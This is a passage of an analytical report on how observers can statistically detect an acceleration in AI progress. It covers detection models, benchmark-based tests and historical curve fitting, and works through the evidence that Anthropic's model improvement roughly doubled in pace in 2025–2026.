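where σ is the typical distance from the line, here 3/√2 or about 2.1 points. Two standard errors fall to 0.8 points after only seven years.

So with equally jagged growth rates, detecting an acceleration could take seven years or 56, depending on whether shocks fade. Real economies are somewhere in between. An AI capability index probably contains both shocks that fade and shocks that last, because an error in measuring one model needn't affect the next, while a lucky discovery benefits every later model. Anyone who claims that the index's slope has changed should say which kind of shock they assumed.

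### When each improvement brings the next one sooner

In these examples, the growth rate changes once and then stays constant. In the feedback loop that I. J. Good imagined, each improvement would help produce the next, so growth would keep speeding up and the evidence should build faster. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how soon an observer could tell such a process from steady exponential growth.

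In this model, AI capability A rises in jumps. Each improvement multiplies A by a factor m, and improvements arrive at random times, at an average rate proportional to A^ε. If the growth exponent ε is zero, the rate is constant and capability grows exponentially. If ε is positive, each improvement shortens the expected wait for the next.

The exponent ε is how strongly extra research labour increases progress minus how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Li and colleagues take central estimates of 1.40 and 1.01 for these quantities from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues, so ε = 0.39. Both numbers are very uncertain. One estimate of the ratio of the first to the second has a 90 per cent interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and if the ratio is below 1, growth slows down instead of speeding up.

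Suppose that each improvement doubles capability and that the first takes 4.5 months on average. Each later wait is on average 2^(−0.39) times the one before, or 76 per cent as long, so the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. This infinite series of waits adds up to only 19 months on average, at which point capability in the model is infinite. Because the waits are random, the date varies, with a 90 per cent chance that it falls between about 10 and 32 months after the start. Chan and colleagues treat infinite progress as the point where the equations stop applying, not as something that would happen.

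The observer has to choose between two hypotheses. Either improvements keep arriving at their original rate, or each one raises the logarithm of the rate by

ℓ = ε ln m.

She watches n waits and then decides once. She wants at most a 5 per cent chance of error, whichever hypothesis is true.

After j improvements, the log rates under the two hypotheses differ by jℓ. When the gap is small, the next wait adds evidence in proportion to its square. The total is therefore about ℓ²(1² + 2² + … + n²), or roughly ℓ²n³/3. The observer can decide once the square root of this total reaches 2z, where z is 1.645 for an error rate of 5 per cent. Solving for n gives

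n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3).

Li and colleagues call this a cube-root law. Halving ℓ raises the number of improvements needed by only 59 per cent, because the gap between the hypotheses keeps widening. Small accelerations are therefore less of an obstacle than in the example of the country with independent shocks, where halving the change quadrupled the wait.

For improvements that double capability, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 2, or 0.27. The formula gives 7.6, but the true minimum is nine, because the formula is exact only in the limit of very small ℓ. For improvements of 1 per cent, ℓ is 0.0039, the formula gives 129, and the true minimum is 130. When the observer decides, the expected time left has fallen to e^(−ℓn) times its starting value.

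| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Growth in capability by then | Average time to see them | Average time left | Share of expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 8 days | 1% |

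The observer can detect an acceleration far more easily when progress comes in small steps, because each improvement gives her another wait to time. With 130 waits, those that are short or long by chance largely cancel out. With only nine, the rate has to change much more before she can rule out luck. The same underlying feedback could therefore be obvious early or go unnoticed almost until the end, depending on the size of the steps.

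Even an early answer might not leave enough time to prepare. Suppose a government needs a year. With improvements of 1 per cent, only about ten months remain on average when the observer decides. With doublings, a government that started preparing on the first day, before there was any evidence, would still be too late 14 per cent of the time. The government would have to act on weaker evidence than this test requires, so its decision would depend on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

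Li and colleagues deliberately made the problem easy. Their observer sees every improvement and knows exactly when it arrived. She also knows the starting rate and how quickly it would rise if progress were accelerating. The acceleration begins at the start of her records, so she doesn't have to look for a change point. If she didn't know the starting rate, she would probably need about 1.59 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this figure. If each improvement were 1 per cent, she would then need about 206 of them and would have 45 per cent of the expected time left instead of 60 per cent.

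Real observers cannot even count improvements reliably. Li and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026. OpenAI withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Some of the others may also contain mistakes, and many belong to families of related results, so the 719 remaining manuscripts can't be counted as 719 new ideas. Deciding what counts as one improvement in AI research would be at least as hard.

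The months in the table are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the typical size of an improvement, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power and data. It also assumes that researchers benefit from each improvement at once. If they instead have to wait a fixed time before using each one, capability never becomes infinite in a finite time, however short the delay, although it can still grow much faster than exponentially. The original model is useful mainly for setting a minimum on the number of improvements an observer must see in records of this kind. If an ideal observer needs 130 to tell an acceleration from steady growth, someone with only a blurred version of the same records needs at least that many.

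### Accelerations too small to rule out

An observer who finds no acceleration cannot conclude from any fixed number of improvements that there is none. However many she has seen, a slight enough acceleration would have produced almost exactly the same waits between them.

Suppose she has recorded 100 improvements and uses a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the test would detect accelerations of different sizes, based on the approximation behind the cube-root law.

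| Rise in the rate with each improvement | Total rise over 100 improvements | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57% | 77% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 6% |

At the bottom of the table, the test gives an alarm hardly more often than it would with no acceleration. More data would let her detect smaller accelerations, but some would still be too small to detect. After 1,000 improvements, she could reliably detect a rise of 0.018 per cent with each improvement, but not one of 0.001 per cent. In the model, any positive exponent, however small, eventually leads to an explosion.

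Li and colleagues recommend that, before she starts, the observer choose the smallest acceleration worth detecting. The data can then support a claim such as "The rate is probably not rising by more than half a per cent with each improvement". People who report that AI progress is on trend should also state how large a departure their data could have revealed.

### A trial on simulated benchmarks

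*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a trial of an alarm for acceleration in AI. Most of the researchers work at Epoch AI, which uses the same approach for its capability index. They assume that a model's benchmark score rises with its capability along the same S-shaped curve that relates ability to the chance of answering a test question correctly, except that the curve can be steeper for some benchmarks than for others. Because many models have taken several of the benchmarks, the researchers can jointly estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

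To test whether this scale would reveal an acceleration, Ho and colleagues simulated data with a known acceleration. In their example, 600 models appear over ten years, each scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability rises steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, with random noise added. The researchers estimated capability from the benchmark scores alone, then fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, whose position they also estimated from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

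When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months, or 10 to 15 models at a rate of 60 new models a year. Detection was 27 per cent faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. An acceleration confined to one or two companies would therefore take longer to detect, and one confined to a company's unreleased models would not appear in the data.

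Noise affected detection time more than any other factor. Raising it eightfold, from half the moderate level to four times the moderate level, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. This is close to the factor of 8^(2/3), or 4, that the formula for fitting a line predicts. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because the same formula predicts that a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to find as a twofold one, and in the simulations the size of the acceleration made little difference. Ho and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

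The method also gave far too many false alarms. When the imaginary models did not accelerate, it still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely when there was an acceleration as when there was none. Someone who had put the chance of an acceleration at 10 per cent would then raise it to about 23 per cent after an alarm. Ho and colleagues accept that the method is ad hoc, and recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

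The imaginary data probably also made the task easier than it would be with real data. Each imaginary model had a single level of capability, as the method assumes, whereas real models have different strengths. Progress changed speed abruptly on one date, though in reality it might speed up gradually. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates how difficult the newest benchmarks are, because few models have done well on them yet. The scale is therefore likely to be least reliable for the latest models, which an observer would most want to measure.

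### An acceleration that didn't last

An observer can also be right that growth has accelerated and wrong to expect the acceleration to continue. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), they used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. The estimates showed that population had doubled in less and less time. Von Foerster and his co-authors fitted a hyperbola, with population proportional to 1/(T − t), which put the date T at which population becomes infinite in late 2026. As Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026) points out, 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, so the choice of an exact day was presumably a joke.

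On such a curve, population doubles whenever the time left halves. In November 1960 there were about 3 billion people and 66 years left. The curve gives 6 billion in late 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. Von Foerster did not expect this to happen. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) describes the date as the limit of the equation and the paper as a warning about a trend that could not go on.

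IBTimes UK reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the curve came closer to the real population figures than many demographers' projections did. Population began to fall behind the curve only in about 1993, halfway to the supposed doomsday. The population was about 8.2 billion on 13 November 2026, according to *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. The United Nations now expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

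The pattern broke because the researchers were wrong about its cause. They argued that people can communicate and work together, so a larger population becomes better at overcoming the limits on its own growth. The Hungarian news site Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the surge in population came instead from better medicine, sanitation and food production, which kept more children alive. As fewer children died, parents chose to have smaller families, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The global birth rate is now just under half its 1960 level. Parents had plenty of reasons to have fewer children apart from the *Science* paper, which a social-media post quoted by Ta Nea calls a forecast that helped to prove itself wrong.

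No one could have learned this from two thousand years of data, because few societies in that period had both low child mortality and modern contraception. Anyone who fitted a curve to accelerating AI progress would face the same difficulty. If researchers have never run short of chips, or of problems that AI can help with, a good fit to the past is weak evidence about what happens when they do.

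But the break was visible in the growth rate long before 1993. On the hyperbola, the yearly growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, so it had to rise from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 2.4 per cent in 1985 and 3 per cent in 1993. According to Origo, the surge peaked in the early 1960s. By 1985 growth was below 2 per cent, well short of the curve's prediction. The total was still slightly above the curve because earlier growth had been faster than predicted, and that lead took years to disappear. Someone who had written down the curve's future growth rates in 1960 would have had good reason to abandon the curve in the 1980s, when its predictions of total population still looked excellent.

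## A worked case: did AI progress speed up in 2025 and 2026?

People who say that AI progress has accelerated may mean different changes. One came in 2024, and anyone can look for it in public test results. Another seems to have begun around October 2025, and the best evidence for it comes from the private records of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

### The change in 2024

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. This justified a closer look, but simulations by Ho and colleagues had shown that searching for a break in a trend can easily produce a false one.

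Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, describes a stricter test. The researchers took four measures of progress: the capability index, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, a combined score on several mathematics tests, and a score on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. They compared eight curves for each measure, from a straight line, which represents steady progress, to a hyperbola. They fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. A flexible curve can fit almost any past results, so the test scores curves only on their predictions.

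On three of the measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted poorly. The best predictions came from using one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The researchers prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and their main conclusions held each time.

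On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best, so the analysis found no speed-up. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on training them for such conditions. However, the data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change. The three measures that did speed up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can improve models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Epoch AI therefore warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

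Each curve was fitted without later results, but the researchers chose the eight curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had been important. Someone watching in the autumn of 2024 would not have known to fit a separate line to those models. The researchers could hardly have avoided this weakness. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, including some on which progress keeps getting faster. The data support an acceleration, but they can't show whether progress sped up once or began to speed up continually.

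*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised figures of January 2026, had also found faster growth. It calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which means they were doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven and a half. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Companies can increase spending tenfold much more easily when it is a small part of their budget.

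The writer Benjamin Todd looked at the revenue of the leading AI companies in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Excluding Google's Gemini, their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total would have sped up as Anthropic's share rose. Suppose one company starts with sales of 90 that triple every year, and another starts with sales of 10 that grow tenfold. Their combined sales grow 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. An index of the best AI model can mislead in a similar way, because it will rise faster if the lead passes to a company whose models were always improving faster.

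### A curve with a ceiling

Not everyone who looked at these data saw an acceleration. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a coming plateau was just as plausible. They took METR's 50 per cent time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

h = γ/(1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂)),

where h is a model's horizon, d is its release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The inflection point, after which each month adds less than the one before, came out as 6 June 2025. On this curve h is exactly half of γ at that point, so horizons could only ever double from their level in June 2025.

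The S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential curve, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable. They had chosen the S-curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. Without logarithms, the longest horizons account for nearly all of the measured error. An error of 10 per cent is 0.2 minutes on a two-minute horizon and 15 minutes on a two-and-a-half-hour horizon, and after squaring, the second counts 5,625 times as much. Ge and colleagues also judged the curve on the same 15 models they had fitted it to, which Epoch AI's method avoids. They said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, not to offer a forecast of their own.

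Later results soon exceeded the ceiling of the simple S-curve. The longest horizons in June 2025 were less than two hours, which puts the curve's ceiling below four hours. By May 2026, the preview of Mythos had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent success, and a model's horizon at 50 per cent success is normally several times as long.

Ge and colleagues' explanation is harder to dismiss. They suggest that a model's ability is the product of the quality of the underlying model and its skill at reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. When one levels off, the other can keep the total rising, so the combination looks like exponential growth until both level off. By their account, the underlying models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. They agree with Epoch AI that reasoning models drove recent progress, but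 they expect the benefit to fade unless someone finds another technique of similar value. This prediction is hard to rely on because any new technique can postpone the plateau, and researchers often find new techniques. It is still a useful warning against assuming that the pace of a fast year will continue.

### Anthropic's threshold and its evidence

Outsiders usually can't test a model until its developer releases it, so the developer may see an acceleration first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, includes a threshold for such an acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be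 plausibly due to AI automating research rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

This criterion has strengths because Anthropic wrote it down beforehand, set a figure, and separated the size of an acceleration from its cause. But people still have to decide which earlier period had the fastest sustained rate, and how much of the acceleration AI must account for.

METR, an outside reviewer, had already found fault with Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Much of the case rested on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and that the answers were coarse and could be affected by how the questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.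 METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the case relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had considered only whether AI could take over research completely. AI might speed research up greatly while people still did part of the work.

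In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day into its software as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what the figure would imply if a line of code were worth as much as before. He tried several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The assumption about the value of code is the weak point, because if half the new code is padding, the eightfold rise is really fourfold.

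Anthropic's staff were also reporting large productivity gains. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains that a fourfold gain, taken literally, means the company should be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

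By August Anthropic also had an unreleased model, which outsiders knew about only because the company mentioned it in its next risk report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this model, called "Model 2", scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz's later post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The two statements are compatible, but someone who remembered only the first could easily think that nothing had changed.

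### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records. They saw benchmark results for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also held about 15 interviews. They published their conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

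Their main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, which carries the Associated Press report, cites METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

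METR also judged from all the evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team held this view, though some disagreed. They had reason to be cautious, because they had thought a large acceleration unlikely in advance. Further improvements tend to get harder to find, and much of the progress in AI has come from using more computing power, which is slow to build.

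METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training had not caused the acceleration, so something else must have changed, such as the methods, the data, the staff or the help that staff got from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, a figure METR called very uncertain. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The acceleration may therefore have begun for one set of reasons and continued for another, which would make it hard to date the point when AI began to speed up its own development.

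The most dramatic figure came from informal polls on the company's Slack. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. METR's trial with experienced developers had also shown that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

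Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Cotra points out that readers can't see METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that progress accelerated more strongly than it supports any claim about the cause.

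ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying its scaling policy, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the acceleration could show competitors how to go faster. This is a serious argument, though a company that simply wanted to protect its trade secrets could also make it. An arrangement announced in October should help. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can challenge them in public.

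The AECI also covers mostly well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, so METR was less sure how far the acceleration extended to broader or vaguer work. METR listed other reasons it might have overestimated the change, including that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR might also have underestimated the change, since the AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

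### With and without unreleased models

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at the released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. This is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

A single jump and a change of rate can look the same for a while. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year. At one company the rate doubles, so the index rises by 10 points in six months and 20 in a year. At another, the index jumps once by 5 points and the rate stays the same, so it also rises by 10 points in six months, but by only 15 in a year. Telling the two apart requires results from after the first six months, and at Anthropic the latest results came from models that outsiders couldn't test. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

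The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR put it at 1.9 times, and explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Unreleased models can create a false acceleration too. Suppose a company always releases its models four months after training them, and a researcher dates the old models by release and the newest by the end of training. The last 12 months on her chart will then contain 16 months of progress, so the company will seem to have sped up by a third. To avoid this, she has to date all the models the same way and include old unreleased models as well as new ones. METR's data included one unreleased model from 2022.

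Someone who tracks only released models will also be misled if companies start holding their models back for longer. The public record would then show progress slowing, even if it was steady or speeding up inside the companies. Anthropic was already keeping some models to itself in 2026, much as some of Field and colleagues' interviewees had expected. But a model can also stay unreleased because it is too specialised or too dangerous.

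### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The day after the assessment was published, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That week, the company wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in the document it had to file before selling shares to the public.

The figures are consistent with both positions. The central estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, and the interval extends well to either side. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is much stronger than the evidence that it sped up by a factor of two.

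The choice of baseline could easily change the answer. METR compares the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had once sustained a rate 20 per cent above METR's baseline, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But AI may already have been contributing by 2025, in which case the rate without its help would have been lower and the acceleration larger than it seems.

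A similar question arises about the cause of the speedup. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has brought the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic could therefore say that AI has not doubled the pace of progress. Cotra could reply that under the policy a doubling need only be plausibly due to AI, and that the policy covers doublings the company expects as well as those it has observed.

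Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. A reasonable reading may be enough for a warning threshold, because a company that waits until the whole interval lies above 2 could be working at double speed for a long time before it takes the precautions the threshold is meant to trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) takes a similar view of an earlier date, 15 July. It agrees with Anthropic that the models of that date posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

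Cotra also calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the rate of progress if computing power kept growing at its old rate. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If each normally contributes half, the contribution from methods must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of two to three times.

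Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments).

With the same computing power, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner at that pace, so Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times as much. She noted that this was surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain staff had reported.

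The calculation's agreement with the poll is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends heavily on how much labour matters, which nobody has measured well. If labour has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, making discoveries 2.5 times as fast takes less than four times the labour, while an exponent of 0.3 means it takes about 21 times. A calculation that can give anything from about 4 to 21 will often be close to a poll's result. METR also had little confidence in this poll.

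A sceptic can also use this arithmetic. If doubling the pace requires AI to make researchers ten times as productive, and the real gain is much smaller, then AI probably hasn't doubled the pace. Redwood had doubted even a fourfold gain from Mythos. According to Mowshowitz, its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. His forecast is more useful than most scepticism because it is specific enough to test. The top of his range is the lowest figure that METR said would not surprise it.

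A better measurement of researchers' productivity would help, and METR tried to make one in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published on 30 November. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had AI, this design avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without it. But it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. If Fable 5 made people ten times as productive as they would be without AI, Opus 4.6 must already have made them five or six times as productive. The study also covered only one well-specified task, and Anthropic's researchers were using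 stronger models by then.

The writer Ramez Naam was sceptical for a different reason. He argued in his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on real research tasks. If he is right, benchmark scores may be rising faster without AI getting much better at the work that would speed up AI development. But his argument is about another company, and he wrote before METR published its results from Anthropic's unreleased models. Naam and METR could also both be right, because the AECI covers well-specified tasks and real research often consists of working out what the task is. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to extend METR's conclusion to the whole industry or to every kind of research.

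In November, METR also published results from publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its policy. To settle the dispute with Cotra, Anthropic would have to name its baseline years, show the index with and without unreleased models, and explain how it divides credit between AI and other factors.

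### Whether the faster pace will last

One year of faster progress doesn't establish a lasting change. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Cotra calculated by naive extrapolation that if the acceleration caused further acceleration, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

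In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) worked out when an acceleration would sustain itself with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. AI has to become capable of a larger share of research tasks, or the remaining human work will limit the pace. It also has to become more efficient, doing more work with the same computing power, or a company will only spread the same computers over more tasks.

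Tadepalli calculated a return for each kind of improvement. The return on efficiency is the number of times that the supply of automated research labour doubles when total research effort doubles. The return on capability is the same calculation for the most research that the company could do with unlimited computing power. The acceleration sustains itself only if both returns are above 1, because each doubling of effort has to lead to the next.

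| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates meet Tadepalli's conditions, but efficiency only just does. When Tadepalli ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible ranges, progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the runs. That share was zero among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 per cent among the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out companies' need for computing power for training and experiments, which could also hold progress back. But companies keep buying chips and hiring people, so progress could stay fast for years even if Tadepalli's conditions aren't met. The AECI can't show whether those conditions hold. Efficiency is the better thing to watch, but estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor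 of about ten.

### Who recognised the change, and when

METR dated the change to October 2025 and confirmed it on 5 November 2026, about 13 months later. Epoch's first result on the 2024 acceleration used data up to December 2025, 20 months after the date it gave for that change. These delays apply to outsiders who wanted independent confirmation, and some people saw signs of the 2025 change sooner.

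| Date | Who | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Code merged per engineer | Work is speeding up, by less than eightfold |
| July 2026 | Kwa | The same code figures and economic models | Researchers are more than twice as productive |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Its own estimates of progress | At least 1.5 times as fast, but no sustained doubling due to AI |
| November 2026 | METR | Internal records, including results from unreleased models | About twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI |

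Kwa came close to METR's conclusion four months earlier using only public figures. But he was estimating researchers' productivity, which can rise a lot without doubling a company's overall progress. Even if METR's assessment turns out to be right, that won't show his reasoning was sound, because he relied on an assumption about code that Anthropic itself doubted.

Some of the 13 months were unavoidable. Three months after the pace doubles, a company is only three months ahead of where it would have been, and it may have produced only one or two new models. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret even the internal records. But outsiders had to wait longer than necessary because the most informative results were private. If METR is right that the July models may already have crossed the early warning threshold, the evidence for an acceleration may have existed inside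 Anthropic by the summer.

So the main failure was the long delay between a few people recognising the change, at least roughly, and the point when it could become common knowledge. Most outsiders lacked the data to recognise it. Misclassification played a smaller part, for example when people mistook the Mythos results for a single jump. METR's publication only partly closed the gap, because readers know METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the reasons for them.

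People inside Anthropic spoke publicly about the change. The company published its figures on code in June, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, while Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it. According to METR's figures, Anthropic was still improving its models at about twice the old rate in October. By then the disagreement was about what to do, and better measurement alone won't resolve it.

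A lasting change in the rate of progress would be a shift in intelligence, but not necessarily a change in its nature. The AECI gives each model a single score, which could be higher because the model does the same things better or because it works in a new way. The reasoning models of 2024 are a better candidate for a change in nature, because they work through a problem before answering it, and progress on three of Epoch AI's four measures sped up when they appeared.

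Some evidence also suggests a change in who does the thinking. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone, though METR saw signs that it would soon do more on its own. Anthropic could find out how much of the thinking has already passed to AI by having a few randomly chosen teams work without it for a month and measuring how much their progress slowed. The more those teams had come to depend on AI, the more progress the company would lose during the experiment.
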